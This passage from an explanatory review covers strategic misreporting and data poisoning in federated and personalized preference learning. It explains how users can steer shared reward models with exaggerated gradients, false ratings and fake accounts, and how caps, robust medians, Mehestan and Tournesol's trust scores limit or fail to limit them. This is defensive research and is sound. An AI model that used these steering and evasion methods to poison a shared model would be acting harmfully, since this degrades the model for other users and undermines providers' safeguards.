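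In their simplest example of gradient descent, four clients train a model with a single weight x. Client 1 triples its gradient, as if its loss were 3x² instead of x². This moves the optimum of the average loss from 5/4 to 15/16. Putting both values into the clients' loss functions gives the following losses.

| Client | Loss function | Loss if all are honest | Loss if client 1 triples its gradient |
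|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x² | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| 2 | (x − 1)² + 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3(x − 2)² + 2 | 3.69 | 5.39 |
| 4 | (x − 0.5)² + 3 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Average | | 2.47 | 2.62 |

Chakarov and colleagues point out that client 1 gains and client 3 loses. Clients 2 and 4 also gain, because their ideal values are also below 5/4, so only client 3 loses. Client 1 has no reason to stop at tripling its gradient. If it multiplies its gradient by c, the optimum is 7.5/(c + 5), which moves closer to client 1's ideal of 0 as c grows.

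The conflict here would disappear if each client could add its own correction to x without penalty. Client 1 would choose −5/4 and have nothing left to gain from misreporting. A penalty on large corrections would restore part of the motive, as in the toy model.

Real clients exaggerate less when they have to estimate what they want from limited data. In a second example, each client has one noisy sample of its own mean and receives the average of what all the clients send. Suppose there are ten clients, client 1's mean is 1, the other means are close to 0 and the noise has variance 1. Under Chakarov and colleagues' formula, client 1's best strategy is to multiply its sample by 5, which reduces its expected squared error from 0.91 to 0.59. Without noise, it would multiply by 10. Scaling up a sample also scales up its noise, so clients with poorer data have more reason to limit their exaggeration.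 A chat user who already knows what she likes doesn't have this reason.

*Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (2021) similarly found that untypical clients with enough data can benefit from amplifying their gradients. With unlimited amplification, such a client gets the model it would have trained alone, which is attractive only if it has plenty of data. For personalized systems, the toy model instead predicts that users with little data have the stronger motive to misreport, because those with plenty already get nearly what they want.

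Chakarov and colleagues also analyze the case where every client multiplies its message by a constant of its own choice. Let 1/τ be the variance of clients' means around their common mean, and 1/τ₀ the variance of that common mean around zero. With very many clients whose data are equally good, each chooses a constant close to 1 + τ₀/τ. By their formula for one client's error, every client's expected error rises from 1/τ to 1/τ + τ₀/τ². If both variances are 1, every client doubles its message, and its expected error rises from 1 to 2.

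They state that when clients' means differ strongly, exaggeration by everyone makes clients worse off. This condition seems to come from an algebra slip. Their expression for the error under honest reporting divides a sum over clients by N, but their general formula divides it by N². With the corrected expression, exaggeration by everyone makes all clients worse off however much or little their means differ, as long as there are enough clients.

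In the toy model, by contrast, all users ended at their ideals. Each user moved away from the group's average and had a personal value to which the correction could be applied. In Chakarov and colleagues' setting, clients multiply their messages, which scales the common average that everyone has to use.

### Charging clients for large updates

Chakarov and colleagues' remedy is a payment in every round. If client i sends the message m_i, it pays

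C · [ ‖m_i‖² − the average of ‖m_j‖² over the other clients ]

where ‖m‖ is the length of the message. The payments add up to zero, so the server makes no profit. If three clients send messages of length 1, nobody pays. If one of them triples its message, it pays 8C and each of the others receives 4C.

With a suitable C in each round, and if all other clients are honest, a client's best message lies within ε of its honest one in root mean square, and any noise it adds is also at most ε in size. Being honest lowers its reward by at most √2·LGε/N compared with its best strategy, where L limits how fast its reward can change with the weights and G depends on the learning rates. The required C is proportional to 1/ε, so halving the tolerated dishonesty doubles the charge. The proof covers smooth losses with a single minimum and allows clients to enlarge their gradients, rotate them within limits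 or add noise.

Honest clients can also have to pay. At the honest optimum of the four-client example, client 3 has the longest gradient, so it pays 17.3C per round, while client 1 receives 1.3C. Tripling its gradient at that point would cost client 1 48.7C, so the rule deters this. But the rule also charges client 3 only because the shared model fits its data badly and its loss is steep. Chakarov and colleagues' bound on the total payment grows with the differences between clients. If those differences stay fixed, the bound falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of clients.

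They tested the rule on neural networks, for which the proof doesn't hold. The three tasks were recognizing handwritten characters, judging the sentiment of tweets and predicting the next character in Shakespeare. For each task, they merged the data into three large clients. One client multiplied its gradients by a fixed factor while the other two reported theirs honestly, and the results were averaged over ten runs.

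Without payments, exaggerating helped the dishonest client on the handwriting and Shakespeare tasks and made only a marginal difference on the tweets. When C was large enough, the client's utility (its reward minus its payments) fell as it exaggerated more. The rule also worked on the handwriting task with Federated Averaging and with a server that took the median of the gradients. Taking the median reduced the effect of exaggeration even without payments.

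Each client in these experiments contributed a third of the average. The original data had between 800 and 3,597 clients per task, but Chakarov and colleagues merged them, partly to make the results easy to plot. The experiments therefore don't show how much a single writer among thousands would gain by exaggerating.

### Competition, free-riding and leaving

Clients have different motives in other federated studies. In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023) study competing firms that each benefit when their own estimate of a common mean is good and their rivals' estimates are bad. As long as the others use the server's average at all, a firm gains by adding more noise to its message, so the game has no equilibrium in which every firm's manipulation stays finite.

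Their payment rule charges each firm in proportion to the squared distance between its message and the average. In the mean-estimation game, honesty is an equilibrium if the charge per unit of squared distance exceeds 1/((N − 1)² − 1), which is 1/3 for three firms and 1/80 for ten. They also propose a version without money, in which the server sends noisier estimates to firms with suspicious messages.

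Dorner and colleagues corrected their proof for the version without money after an attempt to formalize it with a language model exposed an error. A firm that ignores the server's estimate loses nothing when that estimate gets noisier, so it can lie without limit. The corrected theorem therefore assumes that every firm relies on the server at least a little. Personal parameters could cause the same problem in a chat system. A provider might threaten to give dishonest raters a worse shared model, but that would barely deter someone whose own ninety ratings already determine most of what she gets.

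Free-riding affects how many reports people give. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) assumes that every data point costs its owner something and that all clients have the same kind of data. Under these assumptions, almost nobody contributes if everyone receives the full model regardless of contribution. The paper proposes giving less accurate models to clients that contribute less. Personalization already works somewhat like this, because only the student's own ratings can fit his personal parameters. That gives him a reason to rate more answers, though not necessarily to rate them honestly. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) also lets clients choose how much to contribute, and the server weights each client's model by that client's share of the total contribution.

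Clients may also prefer to leave the shared model and train alone. *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) calculates which option gives clients a lower expected error. In one example, three clients with 5 samples each have an expected error of 1.3 together and 2 alone. With 25 samples each, they would rather separate, because their expected error is 0.8 together and 0.4 alone.

Personalization changes this in another example, where three small clients have 30 samples each and a large one has 300. If every client can mix the common model with its own, no single client gains by leaving, but the small clients have a slightly lower error as a group without the large one (0.278 vs. 0.280). If clients can choose a separate weight for every other client's model, the small clients' error falls to 0.269 with everybody included, and all four do best by staying together. This is the closest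 result in federated learning to the claim that personalization removes conflict. However, Donahue and Kleinberg assume honest data and optimal weights, so their result concerns who participates, not what they report.

*Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault, 2026) uses a design much closer to personalized reward models, with a private head for each client on top of shared features. Each client fits its head to its own data and uses it only if it does at least as well as the global head on the client's held-out data. The global head still determines the payments and how much data each client should contribute. The design also includes a grace period. On an image task with very unequal data, it made the federation at least as good as training alone in 88% of cases after that period, compared with 14% without these measures.

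The private heads make staying more attractive, but they don't change the game over the shared part. They could also leave the incentive to misreport unchanged, because a head that a user fits privately after training doesn't affect her incentives while her reports are still training the shared features. Meghrazi and colleagues don't examine this, because the clients in their setup choose only how many batches of data to contribute.

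### From federated clients to chat users

Chakarov and colleagues' clients have no personal parameters, so their results describe the motive to misreport that personalization is supposed to remove. Their remedy is also poorly suited to chat users. A hospital that joins a federation is identifiable and has a contract and a budget, whereas most people who rate a chatbot's answers are unpaid and may be anonymous to the provider. If the provider charged them for unusual ratings, many would stop rating, and others could open new accounts. The people with the rarest tastes would probably pay the most, although personalization is meant to serve them.

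Chat users also have less control over the gradient than federated clients, because the provider computes it from their ratings. A user can't triple the gradient from a single click, but she can increase her influence by rating more often, choosing her favourite more consistently or using several accounts. The provider may find it hard to distinguish some of this from genuine enthusiasm.

The number of users matters most. In a pooled model with a million equally active users, the pharmacist can hardly move the average. She would have to report a taste of about a million to get her ideal, which no rating scale allows, so she has no practical reason to lie. If she instead has a personal value that is pulled equally toward her report and the shared value, a report of 2 is enough. In a large system, personalization can therefore create a practical reason to misreport that she would not have in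 a pooled model, even as it makes her effect on each other person tiny.

She would need to know n, λ and ρ to calculate the best report, and no provider tells its users these values. But she can adjust her reports by trial and error without them. If the assistant's answers are still too long, she can reject a few more long ones, including some she likes, and see whether the next day's answers are shorter.

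## Why a system that learns each user well can be steered by one user

The pharmacist in the previous section exaggerated to get better answers for herself, and changed other people's answers as a side effect. Some users want to change other people's answers. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that activists, companies and politicians have strong incentives to promote their views or products through other people's recommendations. If a system can learn any taste from a user's data, such a user can give it data that shows a false taste, chosen for its effect on the shared model.

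### Personal models tied to a shared one

In the design that Farhadkhani and colleagues study, each user i has a complete personal model θ_i instead of a small head. The shared parameters form another complete model, ρ. Training minimizes

Σ_i [ L_i(θ_i) + λ‖θ_i − ρ‖² ]

where L_i is the loss on user i's own data, added up over all of that user's data points, and λ sets how strongly the penalty ties the personal models to ρ. The toy model in the previous section is the version with one number per user.

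In federated training, each client updates its own weights θ_i and returns the gradient of its penalty term with respect to the shared weights ρ, which is 2λ(ρ − θ_i). The server sums these gradients and moves ρ one step in the opposite direction. A client's data therefore influence ρ only through θ_i. A company that holds all the data can minimize the same loss directly.

### A guarantee for active users

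Farhadkhani and colleagues' theorem applies to systems with what they call local PAC* learning, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A system has this property if any user who supplies enough honest data gets a personal model as close as she likes to the one she prefers, with a probability as close to 1 as she likes, whatever data the others supply. The same must hold for any group of honest users at once.

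How much data a user needs depends on the other users. In the toy model with λ = 1, suppose ρ is 1 and the student's ideal is 0. He needs a weight n of 9 to bring his personal value down to 0.1. If another user moves ρ to 10, the student needs a weight of 99 to reach the same value.

Designers want this property because it gives active users a reason to keep contributing. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression have it, provided that a user's questions are varied enough to reveal every aspect of the preferred model. L_i is a sum over the user's data points, so its pull on θ_i grows in proportion to their number. Random errors in the labels add up more slowly, and the pull towards ρ doesn't grow with the user's data, so the pull of L_i eventually outweighs both.

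Personal reward heads can fit this description. If the feature network is frozen, the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression whose input is the difference between two answers' features and whose label is the user's choice. If the system also penalizes each head's squared distance from a common head, its loss has the form above.

### From false gradients to false data

Research on hostile clients in federated learning often assumes that they can send the server any gradient they like. Critics have called this unrealistic, and a chat user can't do it at all. The equivalence theorem shows that, under its conditions, she doesn't need to. The argument has three steps:

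1. Suppose a client sends false gradients that settle on a fixed value and bring ρ to a target. An honest client's gradient is 2λ(ρ − θ_i), so some personal model would produce the same final gradient. A client that simply kept this personal model in every round would bring ρ to the same place.
2. By local PAC* learning, the user can get the system to learn approximately this personal model for her. She only has to supply enough data labelled the way that model would label them.
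3. A small error in her personal model causes only a small error in ρ, so with enough data ρ ends up as close to the target as she wants.

Conversely, false gradients can move ρ anywhere that false data can. The theorem assumes that the learning rate is constant and that every user's loss is convex, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. It covers false gradients only if they converge. It also proves only that a suitable dataset exists, and that dataset may be impractically large.

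A user who steers this way follows every rule of the training procedure. Her data look like those of an honest user with extreme tastes, and Farhadkhani and colleagues note that she can always claim to be one. They argue that discarding such data as outliers could be unethical, because the provider would also reject the views of real minorities.

### Squared penalties and the data they require

With the squared penalty, the best ρ is the average of all the personal models, so one user can move ρ anywhere by making her own model extreme enough. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that a user can do this with false gradients without seeing anyone else's data. They also consider a penalty on the unsquared distance ‖θ_i − ρ‖, which limits each user's pull on ρ to a fixed size.

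For linear regression with the squared penalty, one false data point can place ρ exactly at the target. The size of its question grows in proportion to the number of users, N, and the size of its answer in proportion to N², so a simple filter could catch it. The user can avoid extreme questions by supplying on the order of N² data points, but if she divides the extreme point evenly among them, each answer is still about N times the usual size. A chat user who can only choose between two responses cannot give an answer that large.

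### The experiment on handwritten digits

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Ten honest users each had 6,000 images. A hostile user wanted the shared model to read each digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0.

| What the hostile user supplied | Penalty | Honest users | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False gradients | Squared | 10 | Adopted the false labels |
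| False gradients | Plain distance | 10 | Resisted the attack |
| 2,000 false data points | Squared | 10 | Adopted the false labels |
| About 100,000 false data points, all valid images | Squared | 2 | Adopted the false labels |

In the third row, the hostile user's 2,000 false images equaled only 3.3% of the honest users' 60,000. Steering would be harder in practice than this figure makes it look. Many of the false images had impossible brightness values, which a basic check would reject. When Farhadkhani and colleagues used only valid images, the hostile user needed about 50 times as many, even with only two honest users. Each false image also carried a probability for every digit instead of a single label, so a real person would have to label the same image many times to provide as much information.

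In the run with 2,000 points, the researchers also started training close to where they expected it to end, because convergence was slow. With a convex loss, the starting point doesn't change where training converges, but it does matter if a provider starts from an ordinary model and stops early.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the plain-distance penalty only against false gradients. According to the theorem, false gradients can reach every target that false data can. But they chose the gradients in only one way, which they consider suboptimal against this penalty, so a better attack might do more damage.

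Another version of the false gradients targeted the other users' personal models instead of ρ, and it also worked. This matters because existing users receive answers from their personal models, and only new users receive ρ itself.

### What steering costs the user

To steer ρ, a user has to misreport her own taste, and the system then serves her according to that false report. In the toy model, ρ is the average of all ten reports and everyone else reports 0, so the pharmacist has to report 10 to set ρ to 1. With n = λ, her own value then becomes (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, far above her ideal of 1.

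The next table shows what a report of 10 does when users' own data count for less or more than the tie to ρ.

| n/λ | ρ, received by new users | Her own value | Each other user's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled) | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 9.2 | 0.09 |

A user who steers a pooled model sacrifices nothing, because she wants the same value for herself as for everyone else. As the system learns each user better, she sacrifices more and has less effect on the answers of people who have already supplied data. New users are not protected in this way, since they receive ρ in every row.

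The distortion to her own answers deters any user who cares much about them. Suppose the pharmacist wants both her own value and ρ to be 1, and measures her loss by the sum of their squared distances from 1. With n = λ, if she cares equally about both, her best report rises only from 1.82 to 2.08, which moves ρ to 0.21. Even if she cares a hundred times as much about ρ, she reports 8.1, and ρ reaches only 0.81. Only someone who doesn't use the answers at all would report 10.

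### Second accounts

With a second account, the pharmacist can exaggerate her feedback without distorting the personal model she uses. She can keep her first account for her own questions and report her true ideal of 1 there, then report 10 from the second account, whose answers nobody reads. The eleven reports then add up to 11, so ρ is 1 and her first account gets (1 + 1)/2 = 1. This is exactly her ideal, compared with the 0.55 she got by being honest with one account.

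More accounts also make the false reports harder to notice. Nine extra accounts that each report 2 have the same effect as a single account that reports 10, because the nineteen reports then add up to 19.

Fake accounts are common on large platforms. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, cite Facebook's removal of about 6 billion in 2019 alone. Farhadkhani and colleagues recommend training only on data that provably come from a known source. If the provider also allowed each person only one account, users who steered the model would again lose their own personalization, but someone willing to accept that could still do it.

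### Deep networks

The theorem doesn't cover deep networks trained as a whole, because their loss isn't convex and a user has no single preferred set of weights for the system to recover. Two neurons can swap places without changing what the network computes, so many sets of weights produce the same behaviour.

The result also covers a last layer trained on frozen features. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested this case with a network that classifies photographs, and false gradients again steered the shared last layer. When they tested false data instead of false gradients, the hostile user supplied lists of features rather than photographs. A real user would have to find photographs that produce those features, which is a separate problem. Similarly, a chat user would have to get the model to write answers with particular features and then rate them.

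Later work suggests that false data can also harm deep networks, but under conditions that favour the attacker. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) reduced image classifiers to random guessing with false images that made up as little as 1% of the training data. Their attacker knew the model's current weights and could make new images at every training step. Even with these advantages, false images were less effective overall than false gradients. The attack was also meant to ruin the model rather than steer it to a chosen target.

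The two kinds of attack can also differ when the loss is convex. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) study servers that filter out suspicious gradients before averaging. They prove that false gradients can hurt performance on new data more than false data can, partly because a client that sends gradients can react to the honest clients' messages in every round, while a false dataset stays fixed. This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, which covers only gradients that converge and describes only the final value of ρ. Boudou and colleagues consider a single shared model, without personal ones.

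The harm from false data also depends on how they are distributed among users. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) find that when honest users differ strongly from one another, a few users whose data are entirely false do more harm than many users who each have a few false data points, for the same total share of false data. Their analysis also concerns a single shared model, but strong differences between users are the reason to personalize.

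### Detecting unusual users

A report of 10 stands out when everyone else reports 0 or 1. An unusual user is much harder to recognize when the reports cover thousands or billions of weights. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate how far an honest user's average gradient differs from its true value because the user supplied only m data points. For a model with d weights and random noise of size σ in each, the typical distance is σ√(d/m).

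With only ten ratings from the student, his gradient is off by about 0.9σ for a head of eight numbers and about 14,000σ for a whole model with two billion weights. A filter that tolerates the larger error in honest users' gradients also lets through large malicious updates. Filters should therefore work better on small heads than on whole models, although they might still flag people with rare tastes.

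### Limits on ratings

The toy model allows a report of any size, but chat users mostly choose between two answers. Suppose every pair the pharmacist sees has one answer that is shorter by one unit, and she always picks it. Her m choices push her personal value θ up with a force of m(1 − σ(θ)), where σ is again the Bradley-Terry function, and the penalty pulls it back with a force of 2λ(θ − ρ).

With ten users and n = λ = 1, she needs a personal value of 5.5 to hold ρ at 1. At that value the system predicts her choices almost perfectly, so each choice has little effect and she needs about 2,200 choices. With twenty users she needs a value of 10.5 and about 690,000 choices.

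The system would learn more about a user's extreme taste from pairs in which the two answers are more alike. But even if she could pick the most informative pairs, she would need to make about 1.8 × N² choices in a system with N users, which is 180 for ten users and 1.8 trillion for a million. No single account in a large chat product could supply that many. The threat from one user that the theorem describes is therefore most realistic where few participants share a model, such as in a federation of hospitals or a small cluster of users.

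Extra accounts weaken this protection too. If the provider counts only 100 choices per account, an account that always picks the short answer reaches a personal value of about 3.1. About 24 such accounts for every 100 honest users are enough to hold ρ at 1. The limit forces an attacker to open many accounts, so how well it works depends on how hard they are to open.

A provider could also average each user's loss over that user's ratings instead of summing it, so that heavy raters count no more than others. This breaks local PAC* learning, because extra ratings no longer increase a user's influence on her own model. But if reports had no maximum size, a report of 10 would still set ρ to 1. Averaging helps only when each rating is bounded, as it is when users choose between two answers.

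Averaging can also make the model worse for honest users. Farhadkhani and colleagues compared summing with averaging on images of clothing with 60% of the training labels randomized. One user had 60,000 images and ten others had 10 each. With sums, a simple classifier was right 80% of the time for every user. With averages, it was right 58% of the time for the active user and 52% for the others, because the inactive users' few noisy images counted for too much. All the users wanted the same labels, so the experiment doesn't show how averaging affects users with different tastes.

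### Shared features instead of a penalty

A change to a jointly trained feature network, or backbone, is harder for other users to counteract than a change to a penalty. A penalty only pulls the student's model towards ρ, so he can outweigh it with enough honest ratings. If the pharmacist's reports change the backbone, the student's head has to use the new features, and he can't undo the change, just as the nine users in the earlier example couldn't turn the shared direction back.

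That example also lacks local PAC* learning, because with a single direction the nine users and the tenth can't all get their preferred models, however much data they supply. The joint loss also isn't convex, even when the features are linear, because the score multiplies the features by the head. The equivalence theorem therefore doesn't apply to a backbone while it is being trained.

A user can also steer the model without making their own answers worse. Under a penalty, the pharmacist spoiled her own answers by reporting 10, but in the example with a shared direction, exaggeration improved the tenth user's own ranking of answers. Someone who wants to change the features for everybody may then not need a second account.

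A provider can combine the two designs by freezing the backbone and pulling personal heads towards a common one. The theorem then applies to the heads. If the provider later retrains the backbone on the same ratings, a false report can reach other users through the features as well.

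## Capping each user's pull on the shared weights

The surest way to keep one user's reports from affecting other people is to fit only that user's personal parameters. Park and colleagues' Algorithm 2 does this for people who join after the system has learned its shared features. It keeps the feature network from Algorithm 1 unchanged and fits only the newcomer's head.

Freezing the shared features also limits how well the model can serve newcomers, because their comparisons can't correct errors in those features. Park and colleagues' guarantee for newcomers still requires earlier users with diverse tastes. In the earlier example with one shared direction, training on the nine users who care only about brevity fixes that direction at (1, 0). A newcomer with the taste (0.6, 0.8) is then modeled as (0.6, 0), and worked examples get no weight whether the newcomer's ratings are honest or exaggerated.

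A provider could instead unfreeze ω, say, every three months and retrain it on all users' reports. The retrained model has as much spillover as any other model trained on the same data, so this schedule only delays the effect. But the delay gives the provider time to compare the new version with the old one, and to retrain without accounts that seem to have changed it too much.

Another compromise is to train ω only on a panel of people whose identities the provider has checked, and to fit personal heads for everyone else. People outside the panel then have no effect on ω, but each panel member affects it more. In a plain average, one of 1,000 panel members has a thousand times the influence of one user among a million. The panel also has to include people with rare tastes, or the features will serve them badly.

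### Penalties with a limited pull

A provider that wants to keep learning from everyone can limit each user's pull on the shared model. Under the squared penalty in Farhadkhani and colleagues' design, a user's pull on the shared weights ρ grows with the distance between ρ and the user's own weights θ_i. The plain-distance penalty, λ‖θ_i − ρ‖, keeps the pull at λ whatever the distance. They also consider a smoothed version, λ√(1 + ‖θ_i − ρ‖²), which behaves like a squared penalty at short distances and like the plain distance at long ones.

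| Distance from ρ | Squared penalty | Plain distance | Smoothed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2λ | λ | 0.10λ |
| 1 | 2λ | λ | 0.71λ |
| 10 | 20λ | λ | 0.995λ |
| 100 | 200λ | λ | 1.00λ |

The limit also makes false gradients easier to recognize. Any gradient a client sends could have come from some personal model under the squared penalty, but no honest gradient is longer than λ under the other two, so the server can ignore longer ones. In the experiment on handwritten digits, the plain-distance penalty was enough to resist the false gradients.

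Suppose every user has supplied so much data that the personal models hardly move. The best ρ under the plain-distance penalty is then the geometric median of those models, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. If each model is a single number, this is the ordinary median. If nine users are at 0, a tenth user can't move the median, however extreme their value.

The median gives one user more power than the average does when the other users are evenly split. If four users report 0 and four report 1, a ninth user reporting a value from 0 to 1 can set the median anywhere in that range, but can move the average only between 0.44 and 0.56. If the ninth user reports 10, however, the average rises to 1.56, while the median stops at 1.

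With less data, the plain-distance penalty lets an unusual user move ρ a little. Take the toy model with ten users and n = λ = 1, where the pharmacist's ideal is 1 and everyone else's is 0, and replace the squared penalty with λ|θ_i − ρ|. The other nine users' personal values now equal ρ, and each of these users pulls ρ back towards 0 with a force of 2ρ. The pharmacist pulls the other way with a force of 1, so the forces balance when 18ρ = 1, which gives ρ = 1/18, or about 0.056. The pharmacist can't move ρ any further by exaggerating, whereas under the squared penalty a report of 10 set ρ to 1.

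The cap stops her exaggeration from harming others, but she can still gain by exaggerating. The new penalty makes her personal value 0.5 lower than her report. Her ideal value is 1, so she gets 0.5 if she reports honestly and 1 if she reports 1.5. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that in several dimensions, the geometric median can also slightly reward untruthful reports about the shared model itself.

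Users with mild tastes lose some personalization. In this example, anyone whose report is within 0.5 of ρ receives ρ, whereas the squared penalty would give them a value halfway between their report and ρ. This range shrinks as people rate more, because its half-width is λ/(2n).

### Subjects that few people rate

The median protects a shared model only where honest users have given reports. If the pharmacist is the only person who has rated answers about some drug combination, her report is the median. The invented animals in Hillel and colleagues' experiment were another subject on which honest users had given no reports.

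Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, study this problem for voters who each score a few items from a very long list. They call a voting rule L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter changes the final score of any item by at most L:

|score of item a with voter n − score of item a without voter n| ≤ L

This is the same comparison as in the definition of spillover, but the limit has to hold for every possible set of votes. So F voters acting together can't move a score by more than F·L. Neither the mean nor the median meets the definition. One extreme score can move the mean any distance, and a single voter can set the median of an item that nobody else has scored.

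Their remedy is the quadratically regularized median, the value z that minimizes

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θ_n|

where θ_n is voter n's score for the item. Each voter pulls z with a force of at most 1, and the added term pulls it back towards 0 with a force of z/L. A lone voter can therefore move z only as far as L. The table compares this rule with the ordinary median for L = 0.1.

| Scores for one item | Median | Regularized median |
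|---|---|---|
| One voter at 100 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Ten voters at 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Nine voters at 0, one at 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Four voters at 0, four at 1, one at 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Nine voters at 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Nine voters at 1, one at −100 | 1 | 0.8 |

The fourth row shows that the rule also removes the ninth user's power over an evenly split group. The fifth shows a drawback, because nine honest users who all give the same score don't quite get that score. The result also depends on the default value of 0. Without the ninth user, the evenly split group would get 0 rather than 0.5, so whoever chooses the default determines the result in close cases.

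### Mehestan and its use on Tournesol

People also use rating scales differently. One user may give 9 to anything acceptable while another saves 9 for the best answer of the year, and if they rate different answers, a plain median mixes up quality and habit. Mehestan, the full algorithm that Allouah and colleagues propose, puts the scores on a common scale before combining them:

1. It stretches or shrinks each voter's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
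2. It takes pairs of items that two voters have both scored and compares the sizes of the gaps. An average of these ratios over other voters gives each voter a scaling factor.
3. It compares scores for items that two voters have both rated and, in the same way, finds a constant to add to each voter's scores.
4. It takes the regularized median of the adjusted scores for each item.

A hostile voter could distort other people's scales in steps 2 and 3, so these steps need a cap as well. They clip values that lie too far from the regularized median, then take the mean. The permitted distance grows with the number of voters. If all values lie between −1 and 1 and L is 0.1, eighty voters are enough for the result to equal the ordinary mean. Each averaging step uses a cap of L/7, which keeps one voter's total effect within L.

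Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers a ranking on which all voters agree if enough people score each item and every two voters have both scored some pair of items, with each voter giving the two items different scores. More than 8R²/L voters per item are enough, where R is the largest difference between two items' true scores divided by the smallest nonzero difference. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, R is 4, so with L = 0.1, more than 1,280 voters per item are enough. Halving L doubles this number.

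Recovering unanimous views is a weak requirement for a system built for people who disagree. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can always recover a view shared by a majority, but not all, of the active voters.

The test of Mehestan used synthetic votes from 150 voters on 300 items. Honest voters all had the same underlying preferences but used different scales, and half of them never scored the best items while the other half never scored the worst. When voters scored enough items, Mehestan recovered the true scores well, while a median of individually rescaled scores did not. With very few votes, Mehestan did worse than that median because too few voters had scored the same items.

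A second test included hostile voters who scored every item, while each honest voter scored about 8% of the items. Mehestan with L = 0.1 withstood the hostile voters better than a version without a cap, and the cap reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest. But the hostile voters all submitted the same random scores, so the test is weak evidence of how Mehestan would handle an attack designed to defeat it.

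An adapted version has run since September 2023 on Tournesol, a public platform where people compare YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) describes the whole system. The system learns a personal model for each user, which is a list of scores based on that user's comparisons. It then puts these lists on a common scale and uses robust aggregation to combine them into public scores, which form the shared model.

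Tournesol also uses a kind of panel, because the full method was too slow on a four-core server and many users had rated too few videos for it to work. Among users with a high enough trust score, the platform picks the 100 who have compared the most videos, uses them to set the common scale, and fits everyone else's scores to it.

### Fake accounts

A cap limits the effect of each account, not each person, so one person can get around it with fake accounts. If nine honest users rate an item 0, eight fake accounts can't move the median, but ten can set it to any value. The regularized median has no such threshold when nobody else has rated the item. In that case, with L = 0.1, a thousand fake accounts can move the score by up to 100.

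Hoang and colleagues therefore give accounts different amounts of trust. An account starts with a trust score of 1 if it has a confirmed email address at a domain where one person can't easily create many addresses. The World Health Organization's domain would qualify, but a free email provider's would not. Other accounts can earn trust when trusted users vouch for them.

If each vouch created a fixed amount of trust, a user could get around the cap by vouching for many fake accounts. On Tournesol, a user who vouches for v accounts gives each of them 0.8/(5 + v) times the user's own trust, and no account's trust can exceed 1. A fully trusted user who vouches for 95 fake accounts therefore gives each one 0.008, for a total of 0.76. The fakes can also vouch for one another, but Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches can't add more than four times that user's own trust in total across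 the system.

Tournesol gives insufficiently trusted accounts some extra voting rights because its users asked for this. For each video, these extra rights can total at most 2 votes plus a tenth of the total trust of everyone who rated it. If 50 fully trusted users have rated a video publicly, the limit is 7 votes, so a thousand untrusted accounts get 0.007 votes each, whatever ratings they give. If no trusted user has rated the video, untrusted accounts share at most 2 votes, which could move a regularized median by no more than 2L.

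This protection can also reduce the influence of honest people without a trusted address. If the student were the only untrusted person to rate that video, he would have a full vote. If a thousand fake accounts rated it too, his vote would also fall to 0.007, so an attacker can remove almost all of such users' influence without persuading anyone.

Chat companies would need other evidence that an account belongs to a distinct person, such as a paid subscription or an identity check. Their users also rate in private, and Tournesol gives private comparisons half the weight of public ones, partly because outsiders can't audit them.

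### Limits that apply to every method

Better aggregation can't remove all of a hostile group's influence. Farhadkhani and colleagues consider N users, of whom F are hostile, and ask how close any method can keep ρ to the average of the honest users' preferred models. They measure the error relative to the largest distance between any two honest users' models, and they assume that honest users can supply as much data as the method needs.

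If half or more of the users are hostile, no method can guarantee an error within any fixed multiple of the honest users' spread. Suppose half of the users report −1 and the other half report 1. If the first half is honest, its members agree completely, so the spread is zero and ρ must be −1. If the second half is honest, ρ must be 1. The data are identical in both cases, so no method can tell which answer is right.

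A similar argument gives a minimum error for smaller hostile groups. Suppose 90 users report 0 and 10 report 1. The ten may be hostile, in which case the honest users all agree and ρ has to be 0. But the hostile users may instead be ten of the 90. The honest average is then 10/90, or about 0.11, and a method that gives 0 is wrong by that amount. In general, no method can guarantee an error smaller than F/(N − F) times the spread.

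| Hostile users out of 100 | Smallest possible guaranteed error, as a share of the spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 30 | 43% |
| 49 | 96% |
| 50 or more | No guarantee |

For one account among a million, the minimum is about a millionth of the spread, so these results don't rule out a strict cap on a single user in a large system. They matter more when coordinated groups or fake accounts raise F, when clusters are small and so N is small, and when tastes differ widely.

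The minimum error applies to every method, but a particular method can do much worse. If five honest users are at 0 and four are at 1, the average is 0.44 and the median is 0, so the median's error is 44% of the spread even with no hostile users.

### What happens to minorities

The main objection to capping outliers also follows from the proof with 90 and 10 users. A method that protects the 90 when the other 10 are hostile has to ignore those 10 when they are a genuine minority, because it can't distinguish the two cases. Asking the 10 to prove their sincerity wouldn't help if they hold their views for private reasons.

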